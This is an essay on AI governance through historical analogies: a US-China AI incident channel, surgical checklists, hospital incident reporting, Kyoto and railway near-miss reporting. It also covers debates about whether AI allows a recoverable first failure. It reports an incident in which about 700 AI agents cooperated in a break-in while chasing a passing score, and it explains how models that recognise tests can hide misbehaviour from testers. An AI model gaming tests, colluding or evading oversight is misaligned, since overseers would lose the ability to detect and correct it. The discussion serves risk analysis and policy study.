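The United States and China have started with something closer to the hotline. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which the American statement calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese statement calls the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The commitments in the two statements are nearly identical.

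Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

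Experts differ on what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests warning the other side when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give both governments more practice and reveal near misses. It would also require each to admit its companies' failures to its main rival, which neither is likely to do often.

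The old hotline connected leaders who could usually find out what their own forces were doing. A hotline for AI incidents would depend on companies, which may not know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face about a week after the attack peaked. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the American government would have had nothing to report during that week, and Beijing might reasonably have suspected a deliberate attack.

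Even a company that knows of a danger may not tell its government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. They add that the main federal body for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides oversight between several agencies. Each government could fix its own problems without negotiating with the other, and the channel will be of limited use until both have done so.

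A wider agreement looks much further away. China's foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, a Russian state media outlet. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's earlier report, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union also expected to catch up in 1946, and it had little interest in a plan that would have stopped it from doing so.

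Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's own account refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. It also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

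TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because an inspector can count covered warheads on a missile but can't tell from outside whether an officer really decides or just approves what the software recommends. Petrov's presence helped in 1983 because he had a reason to doubt the machine and was willing to act on it, and a rule that only requires a person to be present would not guarantee either.

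## What happened when safety practices moved between fields

A rule can require someone to be present without making them check anything, and hospitals had a similar problem when they borrowed the checklist from aviation. Proposals for an aviation-style investigator or an ozone-style treaty for AI would also move a practice into a new field, so earlier transfers are the most direct evidence on whether this works. Four well-documented examples are surgical checklists, incident reporting in hospitals, the climate treaty that followed the ozone treaty, and confidential reporting of near misses on railways.

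### Checklists in the operating theatre

Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s. The World Health Organization's version for surgery has 19 items, which the team goes through at three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm who the patient is and what operation they need. Before the first cut, team members introduce themselves and check whether the patient has had antibiotics. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms the count of sponges and needles.

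In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients before and after each hospital introduced it, and deaths fell by nearly half. Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reports that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national programmes for using the checklist when the study came out.

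Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to adopt checklists and to publish how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight-hospital pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
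| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Hospitals without the checklist, for comparison | None | None |

Chance could easily explain the small fall in Ontario. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it doesn't prove that checklists are useless. Even an 8% fall, if real, would have saved about 60 lives in three months. But the data rule out an average effect anywhere near as large as the pilot's.

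One explanation is that the pilot exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so its estimate included the effects of any other improvements at the eight hospitals that year. It also recorded fewer than 100 deaths in total. Ontario's study had no comparison group either, but it was far larger and covered almost every hospital, so luck and unusually keen staff affected its result less.

Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of the checklist at a Chilean hospital, suggests this may explain the disappointing result. In the pilot's richer hospitals, deaths fell by a third, from 0.9% to 0.6%, while in its poorer ones they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. By a rough calculation, a fall of a third in Ontario would have brought deaths to about 0.47%, well below the 0.65% that Urbach and colleagues found.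 Different starting points therefore explain some of the gap between the pilot and Ontario, but probably not all of it.

The surgeon Lucian Leape attributed Ontario's poor result to hospitals completing the checklist on paper without properly using it. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) describes his doubts about those reports. Staff can tick all 19 boxes without stopping to talk. Leape may well be right, but supporters of the checklist could explain away any bad result this way. Settling the matter would require observers in the operating theatre, and the Ontario study had none.

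Results from places that put more work into adoption give him some support. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* includes an account by Berry and colleagues of a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina, which trained surgical teams and involved hospital executives. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at the 14 hospitals that completed it and did not fall at the others. However, the hospitals that completed the programme were probably better run than the others, which may explain some of the difference.

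Scotland introduced the surgical checklist nationwide as part of a safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of checklist studies, reports that deaths after surgery fell by 37%. The death rate had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year beforehand, and fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were adopting the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement, which makes a general rise in the quality of care a less likely explanation. But the programme included other changes to surgical care, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the checklist.

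Another review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results elsewhere. In one American study it covered, infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but deaths did not fall, and neither did infections after most other kinds of surgery. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist saves some lives where teams use it properly, but that ordering teams to adopt one does not make them use it properly.

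### Filing cabinets instead of investigations

Hospitals also borrowed aviation's system of incident reports. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae illustrates what its supporters hoped for with a faulty orange wire. If someone finds one in an aircraft, the whole industry can quickly check every aircraft of that type. In England and Wales, staff filed enormous numbers of reports, but Macrae argues that hospitals learned little from them because they copied the reporting and left out most of what airlines do with reports afterwards.

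| Step | Airlines, as Macrae describes them | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to report | Specific events that matter most, plus a general category | Anything that harmed or could have harmed a patient |
| Receiving the report | A safety team independent of line managers | Often the reporter's own manager |
| Using it | A prompt to investigate | An entry in a database |
| Serious cases | An independent national investigator | No such body in England until 2017 |
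| Following up | Managers answer for the improvements made | Often little feedback, with report counts used to judge the hospital |

These omissions made one another worse. A definition that covers almost everything brings in many routine reports. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national system, some 340,000, were falls, a problem everyone already knew about. Spending an hour on each incident would keep about 1,000 people busy for a year. Officials had no time to investigate, so they counted the reports instead, and the counts are misleading. Fewer reports may mean that a ward has become safer, or that its staff have given up reporting. Many reports of the same error suggest that staff are willing to speak up and that nobody is fixing the problem.

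Macrae had advised the parliamentary committee that recommended an independent investigator for England's hospitals, so he was not a neutral observer. He also compares hospitals with airlines at their best, though the warnings before the 2025 collision near Washington show that aviation too can collect reports without acting on them. He does not measure whether hospitals that investigate more have fewer accidents. But his explanation is easier to check than a general complaint about culture, because he describes particular missing steps.

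Some of the difficulty comes from medicine itself. A lesson about the wiring in one aircraft applies to every aircraft of the same design, but patients differ, and many are frail enough to be harmed even with good care. In *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, Macrae and Stewart still think hospitals can learn from other industries, but they warn against simplified stories about how those industries became safe.

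England's independent healthcare investigator began work in 2017, supplying one of the missing steps nearly 15 years after national reporting began. It later gained a firmer legal basis, including protection for what staff tell it. It may not last in that form, because a 2025 review for the government recommended moving it into the body that regulates hospitals, whereas aviation, with good reason, keeps investigation separate from regulation.

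### From ozone to climate

The negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had the ozone treaty as a model. Each treaty followed a general convention that contained no binding cuts. Both set limits relative to a past year and required more of rich countries, and the negotiators of both could draw on an international science panel. Under Kyoto, industrialised countries agreed to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012.

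The results were very different. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Most of the countries that stayed in met their targets, some easily because their heavy industry had collapsed along with communism. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that national self-interest explains most of the difference. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he uses an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. The American government had expected the ozone treaty's benefits to far exceed its cost. Kyoto's expected benefits were so low partly because it set no limits for developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest, so American cuts would have done little to slow warming. The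 ozone treaty eventually required developing countries to make cuts too.

A comparison with Britain supports his explanation. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point out that the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while Britain was reluctant about ozone and keen on climate. Costs probably explain at least part of this reversal, which a general liking for treaties can't explain. Britain had a large CFC industry to protect in the 1980s, and in the 1990s its power stations were switching from coal to gas anyway, which made its Kyoto target cheap to meet.

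Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis can't be applied meaningfully to climate change. He may be right about how governments *should* decide, but Sunstein is also explaining what they did, and governments can act on a bad estimate. Magraw also objects that far more activities cause climate change than ever damaged the ozone layer. This fits Sunstein's account, because it helps explain why emissions cuts looked so expensive.

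Scott Barrett, the economist who analysed the ozone treaty's trade ban, emphasised that the Kyoto Protocol did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out, so joining brought no commercial advantage. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added as a penalty. But members could still negotiate their targets for that period and could leave if they disliked the result, so the penalty worked only if a country chose to accept it.

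Kyoto's negotiators could not simply have copied the missing parts of the ozone treaty, because no cheap replacement for coal and oil existed in 1997 and a credible trade ban would have been much harder to design than it was for CFCs. They had more choice about whether domestic limits or international talks came first. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) criticises the American government for trying to make domestic climate policy through international talks. On ozone, the United States had started with domestic limits, so it already knew it could tolerate them.

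### Close calls on the railways

The clearest success among the four comes from American railways, where honest reporting seemed unlikely to take hold. Managers usually punished rule violations. A 1908 law requires injured workers to show that the railway was negligent to get compensation, so each side had a financial reason to blame the other.

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration began trials of a confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's. As in aviation, an outside agency (eventually NASA) removed names from the reports, and workers who reported certain mistakes could not be disciplined for them. At each site, a team of union representatives, managers and federal inspectors looked for causes and proposed remedies, and senior managers decided whether to adopt them.

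In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (2019), Ranney, Davey and colleagues followed four sites for five years each. The kinds of derailment they counted differed somewhat between sites.

| Site | Change in derailments | Change at a comparison site | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, freight | Down 41% | Up 9%, not significant | Withdrew |
| 2, passenger | Down 30% when workers used the system actively | None available | Stayed |
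| 3, passenger | Down 20%, not significant | None available | Stayed |
| 4, freight | Down 41%, not significant | Down 39% | Withdrew |

A simple before-and-after study of Site 4 would have been misleading. Derailments there fell by the same proportion as at Site 1, but they fell almost as much in parts of the same railway that did not have the system, so Ranney and colleagues concluded that the system had made no difference at Site 4. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison site, so the same problem could have gone unnoticed there. Site 1 provides the best evidence, though it started with more than twice the derailment rate of its comparison site, and places with unusually bad records often improve anyway.

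Site 2 adds evidence of how the reporting system could prevent accidents. Train crews sometimes damaged a switch by driving through it when it was set the wrong way. Some used to try to repair it themselves to avoid punishment, and the next train could then derail. Once it was safe to report the damage, crews told a manager, who sent someone qualified to fix it. In periods when workers stopped reporting damaged switches, these derailments returned to roughly their old level.

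Site 4 collected more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site. Some workers there seemed to report mainly to escape discipline and gave few useful details, and the union did not help carry out remedies. As in the hospitals, a large number of reports was weak evidence of learning.

The benefits became harder to see as the programme grew. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found that participating railways sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently. The researchers could not rule out other causes. Only one railway in the evaluation formally tracked whether its remedies worked. Of 232 remedies the researchers classified, 44% were administrative, such as new procedures, and only 16% were engineering changes. The teams that analysed the reports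 often lacked the authority or money to do more.

America's largest freight railways all promised to join C3RS, a confidential system for reporting close calls, in March 2023, a month after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes one railway's trial of the system at three terminals, initially for only 12 months. Workers did not trust it, perhaps because the company had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year. One terminal's team replaced some outdated terminology but did not propose the change for other terminals, though it thought they probably had the same problem. United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles in 1974 similarly stayed within the company.

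Ranney and colleagues worked mostly for the Department of Transportation, which also ran the programme. The railway agency used their results to win funding and recruit members. But they reported in detail the failure at Site 4 and the withdrawal of both freight railways, which makes their favourable findings more believable.

### Copied forms and missing powers

In each case, the visible part of the practice was the easiest to copy. A hospital can print a checklist in an afternoon and buy a reporting database within a year, and diplomats can reuse the structure of a treaty. The powers and habits that supported the practice took longer to copy, or nobody tried. The railways copied the most beyond the visible part, including an outside body to keep names confidential and a team with a duty to respond. Three of their four trials had encouraging results.

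The remedy depends on why part of the system was missing. England could have created a hospital investigator years earlier, and railways could give their review teams more authority now, so in those cases the remedy is to copy the rest of the system. Trust takes longer to build, because workers need time to see that nobody who reports gets punished. The Kyoto Protocol lacked a cheap substitute for fossil fuels, which better treaty design could not have supplied. Advice to copy a practice more faithfully would therefore help where investigators, authority or trust were missing, but would have been nearly useless for Kyoto.

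The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that missing powers caused the poor results. Hospitals and railways that adopted the whole system may also have had better managers, who would have improved safety without it. Unlike the auditors in the Gujarat study, the thorough and superficial versions were not assigned at random.

Pilot results shrank in both cases where researchers measured them at a larger scale. It matters a great deal to anyone planning a transfer whether the pilot overstated the benefit or the wider programme carried out the practice badly. More effort won't reproduce a result that came from luck or unusually keen staff, but training and observation might recover much of the lost benefit if hospitals were only ticking boxes. Ontario probably had some of both problems. Scotland's experience suggests that a national programme can still work well, but it would be unwise to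 plan on the full effect of a pilot.

Four cases also can't show how often transfers succeed, because they are not a random sample. Researchers write about striking successes and well-known disappointments, but seldom about a borrowed practice that a firm drops. A transfer that works completely is also easy to miss, since after a few decades people think of the practice as the new field's own.

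## Which conditions AI meets and which it does not

The Kyoto negotiators could copy much of the ozone treaty's structure, but not the cheap substitutes that made it work. Several of the factors that reduced past risks likewise depend on conditions that AI may not meet, and five of these matter most. People must have time to correct mistakes, and must still be able to correct them after the first serious failure. Tests must show how a system will behave in ordinary use. Regulators must be able to find the producers, and the people in charge must benefit from being careful.

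Vermeer (2024) also tried to match rules to the features of a technology. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, his report for RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with four older technologies. The table gives his ratings for those four. The last column, for frontier AI in 2026, is not from his report.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering in the 1970s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
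|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High cost of entry | Yes | Falling | No | No | Yes, but falling for any given ability |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips yes, trained models no |

Vermeer suggests borrowing from nuclear controls if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, he suggests looking to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on rules among themselves. He is wary of copying the controls on encryption. The American government failed to keep encryption software from spreading, because people could easily copy it and free-speech law cast doubt on the government's power to stop them from publishing it.

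A frontier model resembles nuclear technology while it stays on its developer's computers, but it is much more like encryption software once somebody publishes or steals it. The most suitable rules could therefore change in a day.

### Time to correct mistakes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have decades to adapt to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe four stages that each take time: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. Electric generators barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before electricity saved them much.

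Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer ones are harder to check.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted, however cautious hospitals and courts are. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through the institutions they worked for. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler"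 after an update. X took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept using it.

The group cares most about AI use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules about how they use their own models, and they can start using a new one immediately. If it speeds up their research, the next model arrives sooner, even if factories are slow to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many limits on what AI can do are outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also doubt that AI is close to improving itself unaided. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

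On the economy, the evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan, who still expects AI's main effects to take decades (Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, 2026). Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, while the writer's bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a problem with a transfer.

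But the attack on Hugging Face does not fit easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of risk, because the model that led it was a prototype that OpenAI had never released, so the harm came during development. They could fairly reply that a model with tools and a route to the internet is already in use, and that ordinary computer security could have contained it. But that reply means the dangerous stage can begin inside a developer's offices, long before customers and most regulators have any influence.

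Lawmakers are slow by comparison. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. (It measures length by how long a skilled person needs.) More recent growth looked faster. At the slower rate:

growth while a law is under way = 2^(months taken ÷ 7)

California's SB 53 took effect about 12 months after it was introduced, enough time for roughly a threefold increase. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. At the same rate, those 64 months are enough for an increase of more than 500-fold. The Commission's first draft had no specific rules for such models, so lawmakers had to add them during the process.

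These figures make the problem look somewhat bigger than it is. METR's tasks are mostly programming problems that a computer can mark, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests are weak evidence of practical usefulness. Also, a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

Governments can also act without a new law. In June 2026 the American government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable, apparently through export controls. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the ban because it proved that a government could stop an AI model, though he thought officials had acted from bad motives and "like a clown show". If officials want to act, speed is less of an obstacle than it seems, but quick decisions made without agreed criteria can easily be bad.

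### A first failure that people can recover from

Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study one crash and prevent the next. Some people think this will not work for AI that is far more capable than humans, often called *superintelligence*. The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field of AI safety. The argument goes roughly as follows:

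1. People can safely test a method of control only on systems too weak to overpower them.
2. Sooner or later, they will have to rely on it for a system that is strong enough.
3. A weak system may cooperate because rebellion would fail, whatever its aims. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about a strong one.
4. If the method fails on a strong system, that system can stop people from correcting the mistake.

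So the method has to work on the first attempt that matters. This conclusion is hard to avoid if all four steps are true, and most disagreement is about the second and fourth.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any such moment will come. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects many competing companies to sell AI systems that have similar abilities and improve gradually. People would deal with most problems as they appeared. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi company would notice and replace it. Armies and companies already face the danger that the people running them will stop obeying those they answer to, and they have ways to deal with it. Competition would limit what any one system could do, and liability insurance would cover much of the harm to bystanders.

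Hanson also thinks early work on control is poor value. Engineers usually learn to control a machine by studying how it does real tasks, and money invested now would pay for more research later. He accepts that early work would make more sense if one team could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. He considers this unlikely because, although small fields often advance in jumps, the jumps tend to average out across a field as broad as mental work.

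The best reply to him is that gradual progress can still cross a dangerous threshold. The AI Futures Project similarly points out that its own forecasts of very fast growth contain no sudden jumps. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on LessWrong, also argues that AI need not resemble past technologies just because it arrives gradually. And competition protects people only if the competing systems don't cooperate against them.

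The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote in 2022 that no recent system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another have since cooperated in a break-in, which weakens that reassurance. However, the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score, and they all belonged to one company, so the case doesn't show that rival companies' systems would cooperate. People also stopped the attack, traced it and repaired the weaknesses they found. Hanson would expect this, and so would Yudkowsky if the systems were still too weak to win.

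Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will make a system prove itself in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would soon be switched off, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. These trials should catch systems that are clumsy or take orders too literally, but they work less well against a system that understands it is being tested.

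The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they allow time to find something better. It doubts they would contain a much more capable system. A good password protects an email account from ordinary criminals but probably not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore also check whether their employees are loyal, and the group thinks developers will similarly need systems that don't want to harm people.

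Some people inside the industry share this worry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the current path leads to losing control. Barak proposes keeping people in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the rest. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks the only plan that avoids both handing control to AI and something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

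Recovery also depends on the kind of disaster. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that AI able to design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine. This is a good reason to expect recovery from some attacks, though people would have to make and distribute the vaccine while the virus was spreading.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong aims a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it with an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that in the first months of Covid-19, some people dismissed a pandemic as unproven until it was too late to prevent one. The asteroid comparison is useful only if research can settle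 the question about AI before a catastrophe happens, and step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to doubt that it will.

### Tests that predict behaviour

A pressure test helps predict how a boiler will perform later because the boiler behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A few products have behaved differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of some gases. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

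Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that the written reasoning of frontier models sometimes includes a statement that the model is probably being tested. Some models also behave better when they seem to have recognised a test. Nobody knows how often a model recognises a test without this appearing in its written reasoning.

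A little evaluation awareness can hide a lot. Suppose that a model would do something dangerous in one of every 100 tasks. As with inspecting a sample of chips, 300 tests would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Now suppose the model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one test in 1,000:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = about 26%

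The testers would need about 3,000 tests to get back to 95%, and if the model recognised every test, no number would be enough.

Tests can mislead for simpler reasons too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

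They regard deception by AI as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Testers can examine the inside of a model, which is impossible with a human liar, and better AI also gives them better tools for detecting deception. These are real advantages, but methods for reading a model's internal workings cannot yet prove that it has no hidden aims.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack misbehaved during a test, which shows that tests can still reveal dangerous behaviour. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of danger, but a passed test is much weaker evidence of safety. This matters most for outside approval, because an approving agency has to rely on passed tests. It affects investigators less, because they mostly study what went wrong in real use.

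### Few producers that regulators can find

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers, so frontier AI looks easy to regulate by this measure. But other developers soon catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were on average about three months behind the best models overall. Mint reports that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones.

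If that estimate is right, rules that bind only the leading companies give the public about three months before similar abilities are available to people the rules don't cover. Defenders can use that time, for example to repair software that a new model can break into, but it is far too short to pass a new law or negotiate a treaty.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not try to keep powerful AI in few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Concentration also has dangers. When most computers ran Microsoft Windows, one flaw let a malicious program spread to a huge number of them, and a flaw in a single dominant AI model could do similar damage. Outsiders also can't do the deepest safety research on a model that its developer keeps private.

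"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that making models widely available would help society adapt if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It therefore recommends wide availability cautiously and advises governments to be ready to change course. It would be sensible to start with measures that make sense on either view, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring reports of harm, building early-warning systems and hiring more experts into government.

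Knowing who the producers are helps only if someone stops them. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, the result of work that violated existing guidelines. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the work and had not prevented it.

### Interests that favour restraint

AI companies have strong reasons to keep racing. Mint argues that their huge spending on computing power pressures them to increase revenue quickly, that their leaders don't trust one another with powerful AI, and that Americans fear China will catch up. But it also argues that a winner probably couldn't stay ahead for more than a month or two. If so, winning is worth less than the competitors think, but they will keep racing as long as they think the prize is large.

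Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about rivalry between countries. They argue that accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, so a government gains little from tolerating unsafe products. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, for example, but not unsafe nuclear power stations. The argument is sound for products like faulty medical software. It does not apply to military AI or to cyberattacks on other countries, which they set aside, and it would fail for a system that escaped human control, because the harm would not be confined to one country.

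A shared interest in survival may not be enough to make leaders careful. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked Jonah Sinick to find past cases that might show how leaders would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six ways in which a case could resemble it:

- The threat appears at a time that is hard to predict.
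- The world has little experience with it.
- A good outcome requires difficult global coordination.
- Preparing properly takes a lot of careful work in advance.
- Leaders have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster.

Climate change largely failed to meet the fifth criterion, because most of the harm was likely to fall on poor people in poor countries. Slow action on climate is therefore weak evidence of what leaders would do if their own lives were at risk. Countries coordinated very successfully to eradicate smallpox, but the disease had been familiar for thousands of years.

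The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match. It came as a surprise, and preventing it would have required many banks, lenders and regulators to act together, though mostly within one country. It cost Americans an estimated $13 trillion and hurt most businesses, so many powerful people had reason to prevent it. Yet senior officials ignored warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born about excessive borrowing. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each could assume that another would deal with them.

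Sinick called the financial crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that leaders will handle AI well. The crisis suggests that people in power can neglect a rare disaster even when they would suffer from it themselves. His evidence was thin, since he relied mainly on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder. The incentives to prevent disaster were also weaker than they would be for AI, because hardly anyone in finance expected to die and some of those responsible received large bonuses. But governments could rescue the banks after the crisis began, while the first-attempt argument implies that nobody could recover after losing control of a superintelligent system.

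Leaders' behaviour in 2026 was similarly mixed. Vermeer noted in 2024 that AI companies had ignored a public call for a pause in 2023, and that many of the people who signed it had also carried on. He thought this might change after an incident that made the danger obvious. The Hugging Face attack partly tested this idea. OpenAI paused some of its work for days or weeks afterwards, but no government imposed a general pause.

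Warnings have since become blunter. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the whole industry to change course. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Wang's warning is striking because it goes against his company's commercial interest, but each company still has a reason to wait for the others to change first.

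### What comparisons can still do

If AI does not meet a factor's conditions, that is a reason not to copy the factor unchanged, but the comparison can still be useful. Hatz found that many of the 43 works she reviewed used nuclear history as something other than a model to copy, and some used it as a warning. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. He concluded that an AI developer can't count on secrecy to keep it far enough ahead to leave safety work until the last moment.

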